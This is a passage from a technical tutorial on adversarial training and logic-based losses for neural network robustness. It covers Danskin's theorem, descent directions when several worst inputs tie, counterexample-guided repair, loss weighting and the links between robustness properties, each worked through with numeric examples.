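If there is only one worst input $z^*$, this becomes $\nabla F(\theta) = \nabla_\theta v(\theta, z^*)$, so the gradient of the worst case is the gradient at that input.

A short argument shows why. Move the weights a small distance $h$ in the direction $d$, and let $z_h$ be a worst input for the new weights. The new worst violation is at least the new violation at the old input $z^*$, and the old worst violation is at least the old violation at $z_h$. Together these facts give

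$$v(\theta + hd, z^*) - v(\theta, z^*) \;\le\; F(\theta + hd) - F(\theta) \;\le\; v(\theta + hd, z_h) - v(\theta, z_h).$$

As $h$ shrinks, $z_h$ approaches $z^*$, because no other input violates the property as much. When divided by $h$, both outer quantities then approach $d \cdot \nabla_\theta v(\theta, z^*)$, so the middle one does too.

The linear classifier allows a direct check. When $w_1$ is positive and $w_2$ is negative, the formula for its lowest margin in the ball is

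$$0.5w_1 + 0.2w_2 + b - 0.2(w_1 - w_2) = 0.3w_1 + 0.4w_2 + b.$$

Its slopes are 0.3, 0.4 and 1, exactly those of the margin at the fixed input (0.3, 0.4).

Networks that use $\max(0, x)$ don't meet the smoothness condition, and neither does DL2's loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version for functions with kinks but no infinitely steep slopes. This version still requires at least one input that attains the maximum.

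### When several inputs are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from Danskin's theorem, that a nonzero gradient at *any* worst input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false when there are several worst inputs.

Suppose a network has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and that its signed violation is $a + 2b$ at one input and $a - 2b$ at another. The worst violation is

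$$F(a, b) = \max(a + 2b,\; a - 2b) = a + 2\lvert b \rvert.$$

Both violations are zero at the origin, so the two inputs are tied for worst. If the search returns the input with violation $a + 2b$, the gradient is (1, 2), and a gradient descent step of size $h$ moves the weights to $(-h, -2h)$. The violation at that input falls to $-5h$, but the violation at the other rises to $3h$, so the worst violation increases however small the step is. This agrees with Danskin's formula, which gives the slope in the direction (−1, −2) as the larger of −5 and 3.

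A step against the average of the gradients at the two inputs works better. The gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2), so their average is (1, 0). The step moves the weights to $(-h, 0)$ and lowers both violations to $-h$.

Latorre and colleagues turned this into a method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). The ball may contain infinitely many worst inputs, but, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, DDi works with a finite collection and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. If the gradients are $g_1, \dots, g_M$, the steepest way down is opposite to the shortest vector of the form

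$$\alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_M g_M, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_M = 1.$$

In the example, this vector is (1, 0). If the shortest vector is zero, no direction lowers the worst violation at a nonzero rate. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, gives the example of maximising $x\delta$ over δ from −1 to 1, where the maximum is $\lvert x \rvert$. At $x = 0$, δ = 1 is a maximiser with slope 1, but moving $x$ in either direction increases the maximum.

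Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties seem common. In measurements from a talk by Cevher on the work of Robey and colleagues, searches from different random starts ended at clearly different inputs with similarly high losses. A near-tie doesn't contradict Danskin's theorem, but it limits the step size. If $a = 0$ and $b = 0.01$ in the example, $a + 2b$ is the only worst violation, at 0.02. A step against its gradient lowers the worst violation only if $h$ is below about 0.013. Larger steps raise the violation at the other input above 0.02.

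The practical effect is less clear than the theoretical one. Latorre and colleagues found that, early in training on CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using statistics from each batch. PGD training still did better for networks with batch normalisation and $\max(0, x)$ units, and they had no theoretical explanation for this. Cevher concludes that the lack of guaranteed descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

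The two-weight example suggests a possible reason. After the first step, the other input is the worst one, and a step against its gradient (1, −2) moves the weights to $(-2h, 0)$. The first step raises the worst violation from 0 to $3h$, and the second lowers it to $-2h$. Successive steps cancel each other's errors because the search alternates between the inputs. This works only if the search finds the new worst input each time.

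### When the search misses the worst input

PGD rarely finds an exact maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, but that the resulting networks still tend to withstand the kind of attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues partly justify the method by arguing that if the input PGD finds is the worst in some smaller part of the ball, the theorem applies to that part, and the update lowers the loss at that input, though not necessarily at worse inputs elsewhere in the ball.

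A weight update can work almost as well when the search narrowly misses the worst input. With a step size of 0.03, the search around (0.5, 0.2) stopped at (0.32, 0.38), where the violation is 0.04, compared with 0.1 at the worst input. A weight update with step size 0.1 from there gives $w = (2.032, -0.962)$ and $b = -0.2$, and raises the lowest margin in the ball to 0.0248, almost the same as with the worst input. The slopes of DL2's loss for a single comparison depend on where the counterexample is, not on how large the violation is, so two nearby counterexamples lead to similar updates.

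Missing every counterexample is much more serious, because the loss is then zero and the weights don't change. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* contains a similar case, in which training stops because an input that isn't a true maximiser gives a zero direction. With DL2, missing every counterexample looks the same as success, since the training loss is also zero when none exists.

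If the search finds the wrong peak, the update can increase the worst violation. Suppose the two-weight network is again at $a = 0$, $b = 0.01$, and the search returns the input with violation $a - 2b$. The update moves the weights to $(-h, 0.01 + 2h)$, which raises the true worst violation from 0.02 to $0.02 + 3h$. The worst input is unique here and the worst violation has a gradient, but the update uses the gradient of the violation at the input the search returned.

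### The two steps as a game

Fischer and colleagues describe their loop as a game in which an optimiser chooses the weights and an adversary supplies counterexamples. The game is zero-sum if one player tries to lower the same quantity that the other tries to raise. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

Even when such an equilibrium exists, the players may never reach it if they take turns fully optimising against each other's last choice. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* proves this for a linear classifier on data with some features that survive an attack and some that don't. The equilibrium in this game is unique and robust.

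A single fragile feature can produce this behaviour. Suppose it equals 0.1 for positive examples and −0.1 for negative ones, and the attacker can shift it by 0.2. If its weight is positive, the attacker lowers the feature to −0.1 for positive examples and raises it to 0.1 for negative ones. The best weight for these altered inputs is negative. Once the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the original values the other way, to 0.3 for positive examples and −0.3 for negative ones, and the best weight is positive again. The cycle can continue forever, although the attacks would have no effect if the weight were zero. DL2 keeps such swings small by taking one small gradient step per search instead of optimising fully.

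Robey and colleagues want the players to have different objectives because a search for the largest cross-entropy can miss a counterexample. Cross-entropy still suits the weight update because, when suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it also limits the error.

Their attack, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), therefore works with differences between logits:

1. For each wrong class $j$, search the ball for the input where the logit of $j$ exceeds the true logit by as much as possible.
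2. Of the inputs found, keep the one with the largest difference.
3. Change the weights to reduce the cross-entropy at that input.

The attacker thus maximises the error itself in a form that has slopes, while the weight update reduces a smooth surrogate.

To test this, Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and ten search steps per update. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly under attack, both for the best network during training, chosen on held-out data, and for the final one:

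| Search in training | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, final | AutoPGD, best | AutoPGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| BETA | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |

The best PGD-trained and BETA-trained networks are about equally robust. As training continues, the PGD-trained network loses robustness on test images, while the BETA-trained network barely declines. Robey and colleagues attribute this loss, known as robust overfitting, to the use of cross-entropy in the search.

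The advantage is 5.6 percentage points under PGD but only 1.5 under AutoPGD, which, unusually, was the weaker attack on the final PGD-trained network. BETA runs a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes, so it uses about nine times as many gradient computations as PGD with the same number of steps. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a better objective from that of a more thorough search.

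BETA, attacking nine leading robust networks with 30 steps and no restarts, came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, which used 100 steps and five restarts. But a version of AutoPGD that also compares logits did at least as well on every network in the same 30 steps, so the choice of objective seems to matter more than the rest of BETA's design.

DL2 also uses different losses for the search and the update. It meets Robey and colleagues' condition for the attacker, because minimising $L(\neg\varphi)$ exactly finds a counterexample whenever one exists. It meets their condition for the player who chooses the weights only if the property includes a safety margin, because $L(\varphi)$ alone doesn't limit the share of failures.

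### Keeping old counterexamples

Adversarial training discards each counterexample after one update, and a later update can bring it back. The step that removed the counterexample (0.3, 0.4) raised the violation near the negative example (0.1, 0.4) to 0.217, which occurs at the corner (0.3, 0.2). If the next step, of size 0.1, reduces this violation, the weights become (2.00, −0.98) with $b = -0.3$. The margin at (0.3, 0.4) is then −0.092, so that point is a counterexample again.

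Counterexample-guided repair keeps a list instead. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study a procedure that treats the property as a condition the network must meet, not as a loss to trade against others. It chooses the weights to minimise a performance measure $J(\theta)$, such as the training loss or the distance from the original weights:

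1. Minimise $J(\theta)$, subject to the property holding at every counterexample on the list.
2. Use a verifier to look for a new counterexample.
3. Stop if there is none. Otherwise add it to the list and repeat.

For the two examples above, the list contains (0.3, 0.4), where the margin must be at least zero, and (0.3, 0.2), where it must be at most zero. The smallest change to the original weights that satisfies both conditions gives $w \approx (1.92, 0)$ and $b \approx -0.575$. Both properties now hold throughout their balls, with a margin of exactly zero on the edge where the balls touch. Solving for both conditions together takes one repair, whereas the alternating gradient steps kept undoing each other.

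When repair stops, the network satisfies the property everywhere in the set. Boetius and colleagues prove that its weights are also optimal. The weights minimise $J$ under the listed conditions. Adding the remaining conditions can't lower that minimum, and the weights already satisfy them, so they minimise $J$ under all the conditions.

Whether repair always stops depends on the model, the input set and the verifier:

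| Model and input set | Counterexample returned | Does repair always stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, linear property, flat-sided bounded set | the worst | yes |
| Single neuron, linear property, box | the worst | yes |
| Neural network, bounded set | the worst | left open |
| Neural network, unbounded set | the worst | no |
| Any model, even a linear one | any | no |

For a linear model, repair stops because the worst input can always be chosen to be a corner of the ball. Each new counterexample is a corner that isn't yet on the list, and the ball has finitely many corners. In two dimensions it has four, so repair adds at most four counterexamples. For an image with 784 pixels, it has $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, so the proof gives no useful time limit. The argument doesn't apply to a neural network, where the worst input can lie anywhere in the ball and can move whenever the weights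 change.

The last row of the table has a simple proof. Suppose a model outputs $\theta - z$, the property requires this to be at least zero for all $z$ from 0 to 1, and $J(\theta) = \lvert\theta\rvert$. The correct answer is $\theta = 1$. A verifier that returns the worst counterexample finds $z = 1$, and one repair is enough. A verifier that returns any counterexample could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, in a sequence approaching 1/2. Each repair raises $\theta$ just enough to remove the latest counterexample, so $\theta$ never reaches 1/2. DL2's search has the same weakness in principle, since $L(\neg\varphi)$ is zero at every counterexample.

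This weakness mattered little in experiments. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for digit recognition, aircraft control and collision detection with both kinds of verifier. Using the worst counterexamples often led to fewer repairs, but finding them took so long that stopping at the first counterexample was usually faster for the larger networks. For the digit network, they also tried searching with PGD first and using the verifier only when PGD found nothing. PGD was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found larger violations. The verifier was still necessary for the final proof, and it often found counterexamples that PGD had missed.

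Linear regression models with one input can be repaired without the loop, because the property only needs checking at the two ends of the input range. Writing the property as two conditions and solving the problem directly repaired 72% of models under a strict error limit, compared with 58% and 30% for two earlier repair methods.

### Weighing the property against the predictions

A network can satisfy a property and still be useless. If all the weights of the two-input classifier are zero, its margin is zero everywhere, so it satisfies both $m(z) \ge 0$ and $m(z) \le 0$. Training therefore usually combines the violation loss with a prediction loss such as cross-entropy. In their 2025 framework, Flinkow and colleagues minimise the average over the data of

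$$\lambda \cdot (\text{prediction loss at } x) + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \max_{z \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\varphi)(z),$$

where λ is a number that the user chooses.

A fixed λ is hard to choose because the two losses have unrelated scales, and the scale of DL2's loss depends on how the property is written. The right balance may also change during training.

For their experiments with QLL, Flinkow and colleagues add λ times the logical loss to the prediction loss and set λ automatically, in proportion to

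$$\frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta (\text{prediction loss}) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_\theta (\text{logical loss}) \rVert}.$$

In the two-input classifier, the gradient of cross-entropy at (0.5, 0.2) has length 0.43, and the gradient of the violation at (0.3, 0.4) has length 1.12. Setting λ to the ratio of these lengths, about 0.38, makes both terms contribute gradients of equal length to the weight update. Doubling the logical loss, for example by stating a property twice, would halve λ and leave the update unchanged.

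GradNorm, a 2018 method for training one network on several tasks, uses a related idea. It learns the weights of the losses so that their gradients have similar lengths, with longer gradients for tasks that are improving slowly.

Balancing the two gradients doesn't guarantee that the property will hold. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as predictions improve, and the property's weight, λ, shrinks with it. If the probability of the true class rises from 0.62 to 0.95 while the gradient of the violation stays the same, λ falls from 0.38 to about 0.05, even if the counterexample remains. The rule also needs a safeguard for batches without a counterexample, where DL2's gradient is zero and the ratio that sets λ is undefined.

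A third approach sets a target for one loss and lets the training procedure find the weight that meets it. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, minimise the worst-case loss on condition that the average loss on unaltered examples is at most a chosen number ρ. They multiply the excess over ρ by a weight ν, called a multiplier, and add it to the objective. After each round of weight updates, they adjust the multiplier:

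$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(\nu + \eta_\nu (\text{clean loss} - \rho),\; 0\big).$$

With ρ = 0.8 and a step size $\eta_\nu$ of 0.1, a clean loss of 1.2 raises ν by 0.04, so the next updates give more weight to unaltered examples. If the clean loss later falls to 0.6, ν drops by 0.02 and the worst-case loss gets relatively more weight. Under assumptions about the network and the data, Robey and colleagues prove that the clean loss on new data exceeds ρ by at most an error that shrinks as the training set grows. If the weight is fixed instead, standard theory bounds only the weighted sum of the two losses.

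They compared learned and fixed multipliers on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly:

| Multiplier | Unaltered images | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 84.5 | 45.8 |
| Learned, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| Learned, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| Learned, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1 | 51.7 |

A fixed multiplier of 0.1 did better on both measures than the learned one with ρ = 0.5, so the evidence does not fully support Robey and colleagues' conclusion that learning the multiplier is important for robustness. The learned multipliers reached higher robustness at larger ρ, but a fixed value below 0.1 might have done as well, because 0.1 was the smallest tested and robustness generally increased as the fixed multiplier decreased. The clearer advantage of learning the multiplier is that ρ has a direct meaning, whereas a good value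 of ν is only known after trying several.

The same theory can also express "for all" as a separate condition on each of the infinitely many inputs in the ball, requiring the loss there to stay below a common limit. Each condition has its own multiplier, and together the multipliers form a probability distribution over the ball. Ordinary adversarial training is the extreme case in which the worst input has all the probability. Robey and colleagues instead use a distribution that makes inputs with higher losses more likely, and sample from it approximately by adding random noise to the PGD steps.

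Sampling inputs with probability proportional to the violation, as measured by DL2's loss, would produce only counterexamples. In the ball of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0.2), the average violation under this distribution is 0.05, compared with 0.1 at the worst input and about 0.0005 under uniform noise. Each update would use counterexamples from the whole failing region, which should make the update less sensitive to ties between individual inputs.

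The multiplier can also be attached to the property, so that training minimises the prediction loss on condition that the average worst violation is at most some tolerance $c$. The multiplier then grows while the average worst violation is above $c$. With DL2 the tolerance has to be positive, because the DL2 loss is never negative. If $c$ were 0, the multiplier could rise but never fall, even after the network had met the requirement. The multiplier also depends on the search, since it responds to the violation that the search finds. If the search misses the counterexamples, the measured violation is below $c$ and the multiplier shrinks, which weakens the property's influence while the network still violates it.

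## Ordinary adversarial training as one case, and the property it enforces

The training loop works for any property that a differentiable logic can express. Ordinary adversarial training reduces the cross-entropy at the worst input near each example, which is the worst-case objective for the property that the network gives the true class a probability of 1.

### From a probability threshold to cross-entropy

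Let $p_y(z)$ be the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$ at input $z$, and require it to be at least some threshold η. The logarithm is an increasing function, so $p_y(z) \ge \eta$ means the same as $\log \eta \le \log p_y(z)$. DL2's rule for "$\le$" turns this comparison into the loss

$$L(\varphi)(z) = \max(\log \eta - \log p_y(z),\; 0).$$

At η = 1, the term $\log \eta$ is zero. A probability is never above 1, so $-\log p_y(z)$ is never negative and the maximum has no effect. What remains is $-\log p_y(z)$, the cross-entropy. Putting it into the worst-case objective gives

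$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{z \in B_\varepsilon(x_i)} -\log p_{y_i}(z),$$

which is the objective of Mądry and colleagues with cross-entropy as the loss, averaged over the training examples.

The logarithm keeps the gradient large where the network is most wrong. Comparing the probabilities directly gives the loss $\max(\eta - p_y, 0)$, which is $1 - p_y$ at η = 1. This loss is zero for the same outputs as the logarithmic loss, but its slope with respect to the true logit is $-p_y(1 - p_y)$, while the slope of cross-entropy is $-(1 - p_y)$. When the true class has a probability of 0.01, these slopes are about −0.01 and −0.99, so the direct loss is almost flat. Fischer and colleagues also compare log-probabilities in their robustness experiments, for numerical stability.

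Below η = 1, the loss is cross-entropy with a constant subtracted and negative values replaced by zero:

$$\max\big(-\log p_y(z) - \log(1/\eta),\; 0\big).$$

Fischer and colleagues used a threshold of 0.52, for which the constant is about 0.65:

| Probability of the true class | Loss at η = 0.52 | Loss at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.20 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

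Both losses have the same slope wherever the probability is below 0.52. The input with the largest cross-entropy also maximises the loss for every lower threshold, because subtracting a constant and replacing negative results with zero can't give another input a larger loss.

### What follows from a threshold of 1

Softmax with finite logits never gives a class a probability of exactly 1, so every input in every ball is a counterexample to the property, however good the network is. The derivation of the worst-case objective began with the probability that a random example has no counterexample in its ball. At η = 1 this probability is zero for every network, so only the size of the violation can rank them.

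In practice, cross-entropy is easier for PGD to maximise than the DL2 loss because it has none of the flat regions where a search for the largest DL2 loss gets stuck. Even if PGD starts from an input that the network classifies correctly and confidently, it has a nonzero gradient to follow, barring rounding errors.

DL2's search fails in this case. It minimises $L(\neg\varphi)$, and at η = 1 the negated property is $\log p_y(z) < 0, which is true everywhere. $L(\neg\varphi)$ is therefore zero at the starting point, and the search stops there. If it starts at the training example, DL2's loop reduces to ordinary training without an attack. Ordinary adversarial training, which searches by maximising $L(\varphi)$, is thus a special case of the worst-case objective, but not of the procedure that Fischer and colleagues use to approximate it.

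A threshold of 1 also explains why the search for the largest cross-entropy returns a correctly classified input in Robey and colleagues' example. A probability of 0.11 violates "$p_y \ge 1$" more than 0.49 does, regardless of which prediction is correct.

Mądry and colleagues point out that a network whose worst-case loss nearly vanishes is robust to every allowed change. The threshold view shows how small the loss must be. If the largest cross-entropy in a ball is $c$, the true class has a probability of at least $e^{-c}$ throughout the ball. With $k$ classes, there are three cases:

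| Largest cross-entropy in the ball | Lowest probability of the true class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| below $\log 2$ (0.69) | above 1/2 | correct throughout the ball |
| from $\log 2$ to $\log k$ (2.30 for ten classes) | from $1/k$ to 1/2 | may be correct throughout or wrong somewhere |
| above $\log k$ | below $1/k$ | wrong somewhere in the ball |

The first row follows from the earlier result that a wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$. For the last row, if the probability is below $1/k$, the other $k - 1$ classes share more than $(k-1)/k$, so at least one of them has more than $1/k$.

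With two classes, $\log k$ equals $\log 2$, so the test is exact apart from ties. For the two-input classifier, the worst margin around (0.5, 0.2) is 0.2 at ε = 0.1. The true class then has probability 0.55 and the cross-entropy is 0.60, which is below $\log 2$. At ε = 0.2, the worst margin is −0.1, the probability is 0.475 and the cross-entropy is 0.74, which is above $\log 2$, so there is a counterexample.

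At ε = 0.1, the property $m(z) \ge 0$ holds throughout the ball, so its DL2 loss is zero and doesn't change the weights. Cross-entropy at the corner (0.4, 0.3) still has slopes of about −0.18 for $w_1$, −0.14 for $w_2$ and −0.45 for $b$, so training with cross-entropy keeps raising the margin there.

The guarantee applies to the largest loss in a single ball, so an average over many balls must be very small for the guarantee to hold in every ball. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, an average below $(\log 2)/60{,}000$, or about 0.000012, would be enough.

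### Four robustness properties

Casadio and colleagues distinguish four properties that researchers call robustness. In each of them, $x$ is an example with true class $y$, $f(z)$ is the network's output at $z$, and the statement must hold for all $z$ in the ball of radius ε around $x$:

| Property | Requirement at $z$ | Refers to the true class? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the largest output is that of class $y$ | yes |
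| Strong classification robustness | $f(z)_y \ge \eta$ | yes |
| Standard robustness | $\lVert f(z) - f(x) \rVert \le \delta$ | no |
| Lipschitz robustness | $\lVert f(z) - f(x) \rVert \le L \lVert z - x \rVert$ | no |

Standard robustness sets the same limit on the change in output everywhere in the ball, whereas Lipschitz robustness sets a limit proportional to the distance from the example.

A conjunction of comparisons can express classification robustness without the arg max function, and Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on that version in their work on QLL. Casadio and colleagues state that classification robustness can't become a DL2 loss, but their reason is that "the largest output" uses arg max, which isn't differentiable.

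### Which properties imply which

**Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness if $\varepsilon L \le \delta$.** No point of the ball is further than ε from $x$, so

$$\lVert f(z) - f(x) \rVert \le L \lVert z - x \rVert \le L\varepsilon \le \delta.$$

The converse fails. With one input, the function $f(z) = \min(k\lvert z - x \rvert, \delta)$ never changes by more than δ, but close to $x$ it has slope $k$, which can be larger than any chosen $L$. Casadio and colleagues make the stronger claim that some models have standard robustness without being Lipschitz robust for any $L$. This is true of functions with a jump at $x$, but a network made of weighted sums and $\max(0, \cdot)$ units has only finite slopes, so it always satisfies the Lipschitz property for some $L$, though that $L$ may be too large to be useful.

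**Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the outputs are probabilities and η is above 1/2**, because the other classes then share less than 1/2. The implication can fail at a lower threshold. With η = 0.4 and probabilities 0.42, 0.45 and 0.13, the first class meets the threshold, but the second has the highest probability. The converse is false. With probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first class has the highest probability but doesn't reach a threshold of 0.52.

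**Standard robustness and classification robustness don't imply each other.** Casadio and colleagues show this with two handwritten sevens. The network gives one of them an 85% probability of being a 7, and the other, which is ambiguous, only 51%. Suppose that the rest of the probability goes to 9 and that standard robustness allows a change of δ = 0.1:

| Probability of 7 at $x$ | Probability of 7 at $z$ | Predicted digit at $z$ | Standard robustness | Classification robustness |
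|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | 7 | holds | holds |
| 85% | 45% | 9 | fails | fails |
| 51% | 91% | 7 | fails | holds |
| 51% | 49% | 9 | holds | fails |

From this, Casadio and colleagues conclude that the two properties agree on images that the network classifies confidently and can disagree on others, but even on confidently classified images the implication holds in only one direction. Suppose that the output distance is the largest change in any one output. If the true class leads every other class by more than $2\delta$ at $x$, standard robustness implies classification robustness, because the true class can fall by at most $\delta$ and each rival can rise by at most $\delta$. The clear seven has a lead of 70 percentage points, more than the 20 needed, while the ambiguous one has a lead of 2. The reverse implication fails even for the clear image, because a drop from 85% to 60%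 in the true class can leave the prediction unchanged while breaking standard robustness.

Casadio and colleagues also write that a similar analysis applies to any other pairing of a property that uses the true class with one that doesn't. An exception arises when the outputs are probabilities and the distance is the largest change in any one of them. In that case, **strong classification robustness with threshold η implies standard robustness with $\delta = 1 - \eta$.** The example $x$ is in the ball, so the true class has a probability between η and 1 at both $x$ and $z$. Every other class has a probability between 0 and $1 - \eta$ at both points, so no output can change by more than $1 - \eta$. At η = 0.52 this allows a change of 0.48, which is a weak guarantee, but at η = 0.95 it allows only 0.05.

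Requirements that refer to the true class can also conflict. Casadio and colleagues note that these requirements make sense only if no ball contains a boundary between classes. At ε = 0.2, the ball around the positive example (0.5, 0.2) touches the ball around the negative example (0.1, 0.4). At a shared point, the two classes have probabilities $p$ and $1 - p$, which can't both be above 1/2. The average of $-\log p$ and $-\log(1 - p)$ is at least $\log 2$, so no network can have a lower average worst-case cross-entropy on these two examples. Standard robustness has no such conflict, because a network with a constant output always satisfies it. For this reason, Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both kinds of classification robustness where possible.

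### The property behind adversarial training

Casadio and colleagues classify adversarial training as training for standard robustness. The derivation above contradicts this. The objective contains the true class $y$ but not $f(x)$, the output at the unaltered example, so it can't measure how far the output has moved.

Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.01 everywhere in the ball. Its output never changes, so it has standard robustness with δ = 0, but its worst-case cross-entropy is 4.6, so adversarial training will change the network. With the ambiguous seven, a jump from 51% to 91% violates standard robustness at δ = 0.1. But the jump lowers the cross-entropy from 0.67 to 0.09, so adversarial training neither searches for it nor penalises it.

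A loss for standard robustness looks different. In their 2025 framework, Flinkow and colleagues derive it from DL2's rules as

$$\max(\lVert f(x) - f(z) \rVert - \delta,\; 0),$$

which doesn't mention $y$. They describe adversarial training as a mixture: it looks for inputs where standard robustness fails, then trains the network to classify them correctly. That is right about the weight update. But in the objective they write down, as in the one used by Mądry and colleagues, the search also maximises the loss for the true label.

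Casadio and colleagues criticise constraint losses that refer to the true label, because these penalise a network that is stable around an example it misclassifies. Cross-entropy does this. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Mixing accuracy with stability makes the result harder to interpret, but most people want a classifier to be accurate as well as stable.

Ordinary adversarial training therefore optimises for strong classification robustness with η = 1. To the extent that training succeeds, it also gives standard robustness, because a worst-case cross-entropy of $c$ means that no probability can change by more than $1 - e^{-c}$, or about 0.095 when $c = 0.1$. This may be why, in experiments, adversarial training looks like training for standard robustness.

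### Probabilities and raw scores

Researchers disagree about whether strong classification robustness is stronger than classification robustness. Casadio and colleagues say that strong classification robustness implies classification robustness. Flinkow and colleagues, in their paper on QLL, call classification robustness stronger, because a bound on a single output doesn't prevent the predicted class from changing.

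The disagreement comes from applying the threshold to different quantities. Casadio and colleagues assume a softmax layer, so η is a probability, and their implication holds when η is above 1/2. Flinkow and colleagues apply the threshold to the raw logit of the true class. A true logit of 0.8 exceeds their MNIST threshold of 0.7, but if another class has a logit of 3, the true class has a probability of 10% and the network does not predict it.

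For raw scores, neither property implies the other, so it isn't quite right to call classification robustness "stronger" either. It doesn't guarantee that the true class's logit meets the threshold. For example, if that logit is 0.5 and the only other logit is −3, the network gives the true class 97% probability, but the logit is below the threshold of 0.7.

A logit threshold is also easy to satisfy without making the network more robust. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities and predictions unchanged, but a large enough constant lifts the true logit above the threshold throughout the ball around every training example. Training can do this by changing only the biases in the last layer. The results fit this explanation. On Fashion-MNIST with ε = 0.2, the networks that Flinkow and colleagues trained with QLL provably met the logit threshold for 99.0% of test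 images, but provably met classification robustness for only 23.2%.

The DL2 paper contains both versions, which may have caused the confusion. Fischer and colleagues use a threshold on a logit to explain why the ball should be removed from the formula. Their experiments require the log-probability to exceed a threshold, which they list as 0.52. A log-probability cannot be above zero, so 0.52 only makes sense as the probability whose logarithm is the threshold.

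### Training for one property and verifying another

Casadio and colleagues tested how training for one property affects the others. They used Fashion-MNIST and a dataset of German traffic signs, reduced to ten classes and converted to 48 by 48 pixel greyscale images. They trained four networks on each dataset. The baseline used only cross-entropy on unaltered images. The other three each added 0.2 times the DL2 loss for a different property: strong classification robustness, standard robustness or Lipschitz robustness. They used PGD to search for the worst violation.

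The balls had radius ε = 0.1, and the other constants were η = 0.52, δ = 10 and $L = 10$. Each network had one hidden layer with only 30 units, to keep verification practical. Marabou can't handle softmax, so the networks returned ten raw scores, clipped to the range from −100 to 100. The table gives the percentage of test images for which Marabou proved each property, from a sample of 200:

| Data | Property verified | Baseline | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
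|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Classification | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs | Classification | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Traffic signs | Standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| Traffic signs | Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Lipschitz training led to much more standard robustness than training for standard robustness did. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend training for a stronger property than the one to be verified.

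The Lipschitz networks may have done well simply because they were trained to meet a stricter limit than the one Marabou checked. With ε = 0.1 and $L = 10$, the Lipschitz property allows the output to change by at most $\varepsilon L = 1$ at the edge of the ball, and by less inside it. Marabou checked standard robustness, which allowed a change of δ = 10, at least ten times as much. A network trained for standard robustness with δ = 1 might have done just as well when tested at δ = 10, but the experiment didn't include one. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for training with a safety margin than for the Lipschitz property in particular.

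The value δ = 10 also makes sense only because the networks had no softmax. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so every network with softmax would meet the requirement. For raw scores, a change of 10 in each output can reverse a lead of up to 20. This is why a network can have standard robustness for 100% of the images and classification robustness for only 34%.

Without softmax, strong classification robustness also need not imply classification robustness. If the threshold of 0.52 applied to the clipped scores, it was a weak requirement that did not stop another class from scoring higher. Training for strong classification robustness raised classification robustness by half a percentage point on each collection, or one image out of 200. Casadio and colleagues count this as a small confirmation that training for the stronger property helps with the weaker one, but one image is too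 little evidence for that.

The zeros for Lipschitz robustness are harder to interpret. Casadio and colleagues write that no network satisfied the property for any image, but also conclude that the property isn't yet feasible for verifiers such as Marabou. A zero could therefore mean that the property was false or that the verifier couldn't prove it. Also, both sides of the inequality are zero at $z = x$, so a verifier that treats equality as a violation would report the example itself as a counterexample. In separate tests with PGD, the Lipschitz-trained network for Fashion-MNIST was the only one to show some resistance to attacks on the Lipschitz property. Those tests used networks with 100 hidden units, and an attack can miss counterexamples, so they don't establish what the zeros mean.

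The attack tests also included ordinary adversarial training, which did best against attacks on both standard and strong classification robustness. Lipschitz training came next. The comparison isn't even, because adversarial training replaced the usual loss completely, while the logical losses had a weight of only 0.2. Adversarial training also cost the most accuracy on unaltered images:

| Training | Fashion-MNIST accuracy (%) | Traffic sign accuracy (%) |
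|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| Adversarial | 85.1 | 83.5 |
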